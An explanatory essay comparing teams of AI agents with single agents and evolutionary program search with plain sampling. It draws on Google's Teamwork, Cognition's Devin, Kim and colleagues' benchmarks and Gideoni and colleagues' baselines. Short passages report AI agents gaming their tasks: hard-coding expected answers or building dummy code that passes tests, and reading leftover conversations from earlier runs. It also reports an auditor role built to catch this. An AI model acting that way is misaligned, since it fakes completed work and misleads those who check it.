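The Fermat agents mainly divided the job by theorem. Teamwork, a feature of Google's programming tool Antigravity, also gives agents different roles. Google (2026) used it in May to build a simple operating system from a single prompt.

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sentinel | Turns the user's request into a clear task, starts the orchestrator and restarts agents that get stuck |
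| Orchestrator | Divides the job into milestones and assigns agents, but never writes code |
| Explorer | Studies the requirements and earlier results, and proposes a strategy |
| Worker | Writes the code and runs the tests |
| Reviewer | Checks the design, unusual cases, and whether the part fits with the others |
| Critic | Tries to break the solution with difficult tests |
| Auditor | Looks for cheating |

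Suppose the next milestone is the part of the system that reads the keyboard. An explorer works out what this part must do, and a worker writes it. A reviewer checks that it sends key presses in the format the other parts use, and a critic might test what happens when someone presses many keys at once. The orchestrator reads their reports and decides whether to move on or send the part back.

The auditor, unlike the reviewer and the critic, inspects the code for faked solutions. When a task is too hard, a model may write the expected answer directly into the code or build a dummy version that passes the tests. The orchestrator cannot declare the project finished without a final audit.

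Google's first complete build finished suspiciously fast, and its engineers found that the agents had been reading conversations left over from earlier runs. The engineers added safeguards and started again, and the new team of agents built the system without that help.

The finished system could run FreeDoom, a free version of the game Doom. The job took 93 subagents and 15,314 model calls, and would cost $917 at Google's normal prices. It used more than 2.6 billion tokens, but that total includes text the agents read repeatedly from a cache, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's count of output tokens.

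Like the early Fermat agents, a Teamwork orchestrator could lose track of a long project as its context window fills. So after starting a certain number of subagents, it writes all the information it has to files, starts a successor with the same goal, and stops. The files partly serve the same purpose as the shared tree in Prove2Me.

The model mattered as well as the roles. The team ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google says Gemini 3.1 Pro could not complete the task. Google did not compare the team with a single agent taking each role in turn, so it is unclear how much using separate agents helped.

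### Seven open problems and two rewritten programs

In August, Google (2026) announced that Teamwork had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. One of the four it named was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, with proofs of more than 40 pages that were verified in Lean. The other three concerned sparse convex optimisation, ways to factor prefix matrices, and methods with provable guarantees for storing a language model's numbers at lower precision.

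Teams of agents also produced engineering results. They wrote a processor simulator that can start a small operating system and whose timing differs from real hardware's by 0.71%. They also improved established open-source libraries. In one, ParlayHash, inserting data became twice as fast and memory use fell by a quarter. The improvements went into the libraries themselves, so they were useful outside Google's own tests.

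Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* followed in November, with results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine learning. Human experts collaborated on all the work. Cornelißen (2026) describes the method in *Antigravity*. Agents try different solutions in parallel, and automatic checks that Google calls "falsifiers" eliminate those that fail. A falsifier can be a set of software tests, a simulator, Lean, or a speed measurement. Each agent receives only the files and tools it needs for its part.

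Google adds two rules for translating a large program into another language. Agents can start on a module only when the modules it depends on already compile, so they can't replace a missing part with an empty placeholder. Their code must also pass the original tests, which they may not change. The first rule is stricter than the order in Prove2Me, where agents can build on a statement before anyone has proved it.

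A team used this method with Gemini 4 Argon on Zircon, an operating system kernel, a quarter of which was already written in Rust. In two weeks, the agents translated the remaining C++ code into about 800,000 lines of Rust. The translated kernel passes all its unit tests and starts on real hardware.

The second program was libgav1, which decodes video. The agents rewrote it in 170,000 lines of Rust, and its output matched the original's bit for bit. But their first version ran four times slower, because the tests checked only the output. When Google gave the agents tools for measuring speed and a target, they produced a version 20 to 30% faster than the original.

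Like Fermat's Last Theorem, existing programs suit this kind of teamwork because people have already divided them into modules, and the old program defines what each new module should do. Google also found that writing and revising code in sequence works better than using parallel agents when the pieces are tightly connected.

### A workbench for mathematicians, and Cogentic

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician involves people more closely. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI co-mathematician* as a workbench where mathematicians direct agents that search the literature, run computations and try to prove theorems. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems and find papers they had overlooked.

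The system scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. This was the highest score of any AI system evaluated at the time. The result shows that the system as a whole worked well, but not how much of its performance came from the way the agents were organised rather than from the model or a larger budget.

Another Google system, Cogentic, has produced proofs with much less human involvement. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that in November 2026 its agents wrote six papers from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician taking part. One paper concerns two-player games, in which an equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Finding an exact equilibrium can take far too long, so researchers look for fast methods that come close. The best such method had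 an error above 1/3, and Cogentic reduced it to 1/5.

In December, Cogentic's agents proved one case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. In a system that includes √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Each system has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Cohen and Lenstra predicted how often different class groups occur.

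The new case concerns number systems that include the square root of a negative number. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the class groups of these systems contain, on average, exactly 2 elements that return to the starting point after five steps. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for three steps in 1971, but for five they had not even shown that the average was finite.

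The agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that a second team of agents, Aletheia2, also took part. The two resulting papers run to 261 pages. Cogentic translated their main theorems into Lean, which verified the proofs without additional axioms.

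## The view that one agent with the same budget would do as well

Teams of agents proved theorems and rewrote programs in 2026, but nobody tested how far one agent would get with the same tokens and human groundwork. Sceptics expect that it would do as well on many tasks, because a single agent can look back at everything it has read and tried, while a team member knows about the others' work only from what they wrote down for it.

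### Why messages lose information

Tran and Kiela give this argument a mathematical form. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that pass between agents in a team. If the agents write M using only C, then M cannot contain any information about Y that C lacks:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The reason is simple. An agent that has C could write the same messages itself and then treat them exactly as the receiving agent would. It would make the same mistakes as the team and no others, so the best method that uses C is at least as accurate as the best method that uses only M.

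Small losses add up over several handovers. If each summary keeps a necessary fact 95% of the time, the fact survives four summaries only about 81% of the time.

The inequality describes an ideal reader, though. A model's written reasoning can't add information about the answer either, since the model produces it from the question and its training, yet reasoning clearly helps real models. The argument also assumes that the single agent has the material the messages come from, but workers that read different web pages may bring in facts that one agent would never have reached. The sceptical case is therefore strongest when all the evidence is available from the start and the model can use it well.

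### Equal thinking budgets on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts. For example, to name the river that flows through the birthplace of a national anthem's composer, a model has to identify the composer, then the birthplace, then the river. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks, and the models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents worked with text only and had no tools.

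Each system could use between 100 and 10,000 thinking tokens per question. The single agent had the whole budget for one pass, while the teams divided it among their members. The table gives average accuracy across the models and benchmarks.

| Design | What the agents do | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Reasons once, then answers | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
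| Sequential | Follow a planner's steps in order, passing results on | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | Solve separate parts at the same time | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | Two agents answer, then criticise each other | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | Answer independently, and a judge picks one | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

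The teams outscored the single agent only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either kind of system to reason properly. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored three points higher than the best team. At 10,000 tokens, three of the five team designs scored almost as high as the single agent.

The ensembles caught up by using more tokens, because the single agent usually stopped long before it reached the limit. On FRAMES with a limit of 10,000 tokens, a single Qwen agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens and answered 26.3% of the questions correctly. The ensemble used about 5,600 and got the same score. The single agent was therefore cheaper for the same accuracy, but this doesn't show how well one agent would do if it actually used 5,600 tokens.

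The single agent's performance depended partly on its prompt. When Tran and Kiela asked it to consider several interpretations of the question first, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MuSiQue at the largest budget rose from 33.8% to 36.9%, higher than any of the teams. The prompt did little for the open models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, debate still scored slightly higher than the single agent with the new prompt, at 45.8% against 43.6%.

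The records also show that the sequential team lost information. Tran and Kiela compared it with the single agent on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and in 23 of these the correct answer had appeared in the team's reasoning but was dropped before the end. Exploring more widely did sometimes help, since on the 72 questions that only the team got right, the team had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. A perfect judge choosing between the two answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team.

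The inequality's guarantee for a single agent no longer holds if the agent can't make proper use of its context. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the reasoning text of a Qwen model before it gave its answer. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Masking words had a similar effect, while irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. Replacing most of the text at random is much harsher than anything a normal long document does to a model, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show at what point a team overtakes a single agent in practice.

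### Cognition's argument about code

In software, agents also change a shared product. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in June 2025. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, one of its rules is that agents should share full records of their work, because an agent that receives only a short message does not know the earlier decisions.

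jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone and uses a clone of the game Flappy Bird as its example. The player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Suppose one agent programs the bird and another programs the pipes. If neither brief mentions how high the bird jumps, each agent has to assume something. Both parts can work perfectly on their own while the bird is unable to get through the gaps.

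Conflicts between agents are easier to handle in research than in coding. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* argues that systems that mainly read are easier to divide than systems that write. If two workers return conflicting facts, the orchestrator can mention both or check again, but incompatible pieces of code must be reconciled before they can run together.

Yan has since narrowed the claim. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that Devin now used a few multi-agent designs. It describes them as a narrower class in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent at a time changes the code. One such agent reviews proposed changes and finds an average of two bugs in each, 58% of them severe, according to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*. Manager agents also run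 week-long jobs, although training models to communicate and delegate well remains difficult. The revision keeps the original essay's reasoning, since a reviewer adds a second opinion without making edits that could conflict.

Telling agents how to organise themselves does not necessarily prevent such conflicts. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave swarms of agents 12 hours to build games, with a shared forum and a shared code repository. Some swarms had instructions to form teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference. All three kinds of swarm produced bad games that did not run at human speed and had incomprehensible interfaces.

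### Six benchmarks and four kinds of team

The broadest controlled test comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tools and prompts stayed the same, and only the organisation changed. Besides the single agent, they tested:

- independent teams, whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them;
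- central teams, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results;
- peer teams, whose members debate until they agree;
- hybrid teams, which have an orchestrator and also let workers talk to one another.

The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% increase on the finance tasks is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Independent | Central | Peers |
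|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web navigation | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft | Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Hybrid teams had the smallest loss on planning, at 39.1%. On Terminal-Bench, which involves command-line work, independent teams gained 1.7% and central teams lost 19.2%. Across all the benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

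The agents' records help explain the extremes. In a finance task about a merger, a single agent worked through news and company filings in turn and did not get far into either. In a team with a central orchestrator, one worker studied the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their three short reports.

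PlanCraft uses the game Minecraft. To make a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs were unnecessary. The messages about them used up tokens that the agents needed to keep track of the plan.

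Web navigation falls in between. Peers gained less than three percentage points, and that gain may come from following different leads and comparing them. Kim and colleagues found that the agents' messages on open-ended web tasks contained little that other agents could verify.

The budgets in this study were much smaller than those of the large proof efforts. Kim and colleagues report a matched average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Ten agents sharing that amount would have 480 each, whereas the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote roughly 13 million each. The warning that teams of more than three or four agents leave each member too few tokens for reasoning applies to a small fixed budget, and does not show that large teams fail when each agent has plenty.

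The systems also probably did not use equal numbers of tokens. Central teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The systems' limits were probably closer to equal than their actual use. The teams' extra tokens make their losses on planning look even worse and may have contributed to their gain on finance.

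### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The logic is easy to see. Let p be the share of tasks that one agent solves, r the share of its failures that a team rescues, and b the share of its successes that a team spoils. Then

change in score = r(1 − p) − bp,

which reaches zero when p = r/(r + b). If a team rescues 9% of failures and spoils 11% of successes, the break-even point is 45%. At p = 30% the team gains 3 points, and at p = 80% it loses 7, because there is little left to rescue and a lot to spoil.

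These rates are invented, but they show that no fixed threshold can hold for every team. If better organisation halved the damage to 5.5%, the break-even point would move to 62%.

The estimate itself is also less secure than it sounds. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the benefit of more agents depends on

0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent score, in standard deviations from the average).

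This equals zero at 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which they convert to about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other number held fixed, the threshold could be from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the link between the single-agent score and the effect of adding agents is no longer statistically significant. They still find that systems perform better on tasks where a single agent performs well, but that is a different and less surprising claim.

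The threshold has had some success as a rough guide, matching the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line work. But peer teams gained on WorkBench, where the single agent already scored 62.9%. Newer Claude models also gained four or five points from teamwork on BrowseComp after starting above 84%, though without matched budgets.

### What "17.2 times" measures

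Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for teams of peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for central ones, where a single agent counts as 1. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work results when mistakes spread through a team. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

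The difference in final results was far smaller. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times as often, and central teams failed 53.7% of the time, about as often as single agents.

The order of the figures still makes sense. If one of three independent workers misreads a company's revenue, the team copies the wrong number into its answer because the final step doesn't compare their reports. An orchestrator can notice that two reports disagree and send one back. Peers can also challenge each other, but they may repeat mistakes they read in each other's work. Central checking halved some kinds of error but didn't remove the coordination overhead, so central teams only matched single agents overall.

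This test provides little evidence about systems that sample many answers and pass them to a reliable evaluator, because its independent teams had neither an evaluator nor a vote. Kim and colleagues also measured a single amplification figure for each kind of team and applied it to every benchmark. The figure for independent teams, 17.2, can't explain why those teams gained 57% on finance and lost 70% on planning.

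### How much an R-squared of 0.373 can bear

The statistical model predicts scores from the strength of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. To test it, Kim and colleagues fitted it to four-fifths of the results, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every result once. Its predictions accounted for 37.3% of the variance in scores (a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373), and their typical error was about 21% smaller than the error from always guessing the average score.

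The strength of the model, the number of tools and the number of agents account for most of that accuracy, since a version with only those three reached 0.360. Adding sixteen parameters for coordination and other interactions raised it by 0.013, much less than the 0.170 by which the result varied from one test portion to another. The full model also does slightly worse than the simple one by the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters (−236.3 against −238.8, where lower is better).

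Kim and colleagues also report that the model correctly predicts the best organisation for 87% of unseen combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. This result is more useful, but the combinations came from the same six benchmarks. The model's data already included other language models' results on each type of task, and its score predictions are poor for a benchmark outside that data.

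The 0.373 can therefore support a loose rule of thumb for familiar tasks, but not a general law or a precise threshold for a new task. The large contrast between finance and planning deserves more weight, because it is visible in the average scores and does not depend on the statistical model.

### When an orchestrator should delegate

Kim and colleagues compared tasks that differ in many ways at once. To vary one feature at a time, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, generated arithmetic problems and controlled how their parts depend on each other. In deep problems, each step depends on the one before. In broad problems, one step combines many results, and in parallel problems, the parts are independent. A fourth type requires the solver to carry intermediate answers forward, and a fifth includes false information.

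A small model, trained as an orchestrator, designed the whole team before any worker started. With a weak 7-billion-parameter model as the worker, the team beat a single copy of the worker on every type of problem except the deep ones. With a much stronger worker, GPT-OSS-120B, the advantage disappeared on every type except problems with false information.

In that type, the agent received a note with an instruction to check its information, followed by a wrong answer to an earlier step. The single agent often accepted the wrong answer, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The team gave the conflicting parts to different workers and had a final agent resolve the conflict. This fits Tran and Kiela's finding that teams become competitive when a single agent's context is corrupted. Here, the team kept its advantage even with a stronger model and a longer context window.

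Ke and colleagues conclude that teams help most when a worker can handle the parts of a problem but can't reliably solve the whole. That would explain why a team can be useful with one model and wasteful with its successor. But they trained their orchestrator on each type of problem and did not train the single agent, so some of the gain may come from the training. They also did not match the budgets.

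An orchestrator also has to learn when not to delegate. Ke and colleagues limited theirs to one worker on mathematics competitions and science questions, and it learned to hand over the entire problem. On web research, where it had no limit on workers, it typically ran three or four searches in parallel before one agent combined the results. Orchestrators built on reasoning models delegated less well. They tended to solve the problem themselves and then create a single worker for a simple leftover task, even when the worker was the stronger model.

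An orchestrator also has to decide how much to tell each worker. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that sharing too much distracts the worker and sharing too little leaves out something it needs. Their orchestrator doesn't carry out any subtasks itself. For each one, it writes an instruction, selects the relevant context, and chooses the tools and model. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system scored 52.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 34.3% for the best of the other agent systems they tested with that model.

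Kim and colleagues found that centrally coordinated teams did worse than single agents on an earlier version of that benchmark. The results may differ because Ruan's orchestrator chooses each subtask after seeing the result of the last, so it doesn't split sequential work into parallel pieces. If so, the gain came from giving each subtask a clean context, not from running many agents at once.

### Planner or workers

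In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models to test where a team with a limited budget should put its stronger model. Their orchestrator plans the work and calls on one worker to search the web, one to run code, and one to read files.

On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require tools, an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored about the same with 1.7-billion-parameter workers (23.0%) as with 32-billion-parameter workers (23.6%). When the orchestrator did not reason, it scored 7.9% with the smaller workers and 13.3% with the larger ones, so better workers made up for some of the missing planning. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits the performance of such teams.

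Kim and colleagues found that on BrowseComp-Plus, strong workers under a weak orchestrator beat weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%.

The two results are compatible if performance is limited by whichever agent makes the difficult decisions. A worker has an easy job when it runs one search or a piece of code for a careful planner, but when it investigates part of a hard web question, it makes many decisions itself and the orchestrator sees only the outcome. Neither study varied the difficulty of the workers' jobs, so this explanation is untested.

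Żywot and colleagues also report a result that troubles the sceptics. An 8-billion-parameter team matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent with the same tools on GAIA and beat it on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 55% to 45%. It came out slightly behind on the other three benchmarks. Against a single agent of its own size, the team won on all five:

| Benchmark | One 8B agent with tools | Team of 8B agents | One 32B agent with tools |
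|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (practical questions) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team also used about 43% fewer tokens than the single agent of the same size. The single agent reread its full history at every turn, while the orchestrator worked from a short record of its goals, earlier steps and results. That record may be the real cause of the improvement. Żywot and colleagues gave one only to the team, but a single agent could keep one just as easily.

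### Jobs that one agent cannot hold or finish

Supporters of teams reply that a single agent often can't fit everything it needs in its context window. Arize's *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Anthropic's 2025 description of tasks that suit teams, which includes "information that exceeds single context windows". The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about six billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 6,000 times.

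An agent that fills its context window can clear it and continue, as Kimi's single agent did on BrowseComp. But any notes it keeps are messages to itself, and they can lose the same kinds of detail as a worker's report to an orchestrator. Once a task exceeds the window, the data processing inequality no longer gives one agent an advantage, because both systems depend on summaries.

An agent may overlook information even when it is in its context window. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use something they had already established. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% at baseline and 8.3% in central teams, where the orchestrator combined the findings. Dividing the work and summarising it reduced this kind of error, even though summaries can leave information out.

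Testing one agent with the same number of tokens is hardly practical because it would take too long. At the pace of the agents in the two largest proof efforts, one agent would need roughly a year and a half to match the work on Fermat's Last Theorem and four decades to match the work on Navier–Stokes. It might need far fewer tokens, since it would not duplicate other agents' work, but nobody has measured how many.

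### Which tasks suit which side

The sceptics are right about tasks in which each step depends on the details of the last and the whole problem fits comfortably in one context window. Examples include answering multi-hop questions without tools, sequential planning, and writing code whose parts share many unstated decisions, although a second agent can still review the code. Using a team for these tasks requires evidence that it beats one agent with the same budget, and in the controlled tests it usually didn't.

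A team has an advantage over a single agent when each worker can do its part from a short brief and return a short result that someone can check. Financial research is like this, and so is proving a lemma whose exact statement is already written down. A team also has an advantage when a single agent is likely to be misled by false material in its context, or when the job would take one agent years.

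Many projects can be divided into separate parts, but the work within each part is tightly connected. Porting an operating system, for example, involves hundreds of such modules. For a project like this, the controlled tests support assigning one agent to each module and working on several modules at a time. They don't show how one agent would compare with a large team if both could spend billions of tokens, because none of the tests came close to that scale.

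## Whether evolving solutions beats plain repeated sampling

The sceptics' doubt about teams also applies to population-based search, where the simpler alternative is plain repeated sampling. AlphaEvolve's records do not show whether the attempts had to build on one another or whether the same model would have done as well by writing every program from scratch.

### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

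Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing one part of AlphaEvolve at a time.

| Part removed | What the reduced system did | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same initial program every time | Matrix multiplication, touching balls |
| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompt | Matrix multiplication, touching balls |
| Prompt evolution | Stopped the model from improving its own instructions | Matrix multiplication |
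| Full-file editing | Let the model change only one function | Matrix multiplication |
| Strong model | Used a single small model | Matrix multiplication |

Every removal made the results worse, on average over three runs. But the results appear only as curves of a combined score, so it is hard to tell how much worse. For example, a reader can't tell whether the version without evolution would have needed 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices or many more.

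The test without evolution also differs from plain repeated sampling, because the model still had to edit one fixed program. This may have limited the model, which could have chosen any approach if it had started from the problem description. And matrix multiplication suits evolution well, since one of the winning programs needed 15 successive changes.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues compared evolution with two much simpler methods. The first, independent sampling, is plain repeated sampling with about 2,000 programs. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, works in rounds. In the first round, the model writes 20 programs from the problem description alone. For each program in later rounds, the software adds to the prompt three randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, along with their scores. After ten rounds, the process starts over.

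The second method therefore builds on earlier programs, but a program that barely works is as likely to appear in a prompt as the best one so far. The method uses the evaluator's scores only to choose which program to keep at the end.

The comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that works much like AlphaEvolve. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with little expert knowledge, and $20 per problem. The test was probably fair to ShinkaEvolve. One of the researchers works at Sakana AI, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs. The team also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive with the baselines.

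### Nine problems at $20 each

The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper, and the table shows six of them. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching balls, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
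| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. Both sampling methods were also several times faster than ShinkaEvolve.

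Conditioned sampling did about as well as evolution, and independent sampling did slightly worse. Because conditioned sampling also reuses earlier programs, the study is better evidence against elaborate rules for choosing which programs to reuse than against reusing them.

AlphaEvolve stayed far ahead on touching balls, with 593 against 438. Its budget is unknown but probably much larger, and it had more expert knowledge. Its population can't be the whole explanation, because ShinkaEvolve also has one and reached only 402.

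The baselines did well on other kinds of task. On ten past programming contests, where each method could write 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of ten, but independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. First attempts at the machine learning tasks almost always crashed, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both baselines debug their programs.

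### Changing the problem instead of the search

The tie on the uncertainty inequality led to the study's most striking result. For a function f, let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The inequality states that A(f) can't be very small for both a suitable function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves:

A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C.

Nobody knows the largest C for which this always holds, but any suitable function gives an upper limit on it. AlphaEvolve searched for a function made from four terms of a known series and lowered the limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Both baselines and ShinkaEvolve also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482. The new formulation brought an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

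Narrowing the search space had the opposite effect. When no circle in the packing problem could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped improving at a score of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without that limit.

People chose these formulations, not the search systems. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that researchers would gain more by improving the formulation than by adding features to the search. Their conclusion is convincing for the uncertainty inequality, where a solution is a handful of numbers and any competent method can find the best ones. It is less certain for a problem like the touching balls, where the methods were still far from the best known result when the budget ran out.

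### Hints in the prompt

The prompt can also supply expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, suggests placing circles at the corners and edges, and names suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that only described the task.

Six runs are too few to measure the effect. If the hints made no difference, three of the four successes would still fall in the group with hints 20% of the time. Still, if one system gets the hints and another doesn't, the difference in their results may have little to do with how they search.

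Hints that help one method don't always help another either. The same prompt made both baselines worse, lowering independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tended to make. But when the prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres, independent sampling found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve within 1,000 samples.

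### Choosing a lucky winner

When scores are noisy, a search can pick a candidate that scored well only by luck. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they used search methods to design agents for the AIME mathematics competition. Each design was a program that could call a small model up to ten times per question. To save money, the evaluator tested each design on 30 questions, three times each.

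The reported figures imply that a score from three rounds of testing typically differs from a design's true accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points. If a search tests 50 equally good designs, the highest score will be about five points too high on average, which looks like an improvement even though no design is better than the others.

The designs that won on the 2024 competition lost more than 10% in accuracy on the 2025 one. A simple hand-written majority vote lost only about 5% and beat all the automatically chosen designs. When retested, ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from independent sampling performed equally well.

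The remedy was to test every design briefly, then retest the top fifth more thoroughly. Independent sampling then found a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. More candidates make this problem worse, so a broad search needs a more precise evaluator than a narrow search does.

### How far the result reaches

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time. One run is weak evidence about a method that depends on rare successes. FunSearch, for example, reached its record cap set in only four of 140 runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods on five tasks and found that their ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

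The budgets were also small. Gideoni and colleagues point out that $20 is more than ShinkaEvolve's developers spent on circle packing. They also point to later work on theorem proving, which found a very simple method competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. That later work makes it more plausible that the result holds for larger budgets, but it tested a different task.

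Finally, AlphaEvolve had already made progress on all nine problems. The models had not seen its answers during training, but the researchers knew that a search could make progress on each problem when stated this way, which someone facing an open problem doesn't know. Bhan and colleagues did use evolution on open cases when they filled grids with ones, but they didn't compare it with plain sampling. Two of the seven programs that reached a known maximum did little more than print a finished grid, which a model might also have produced without evolution.

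### ShinkaEvolve's case for efficiency

Supporters of evolutionary search reply that a well-designed system needs far fewer attempts. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report beating AlphaEvolve's circle packing with 150 programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands.

ShinkaEvolve tries to avoid wasting attempts in three ways. It rejects a new program that is too similar to an existing one. It learns which of several language models produces the largest improvements and uses that model more often. And it chooses which program to improve by combining its score with how often the search has already used it:

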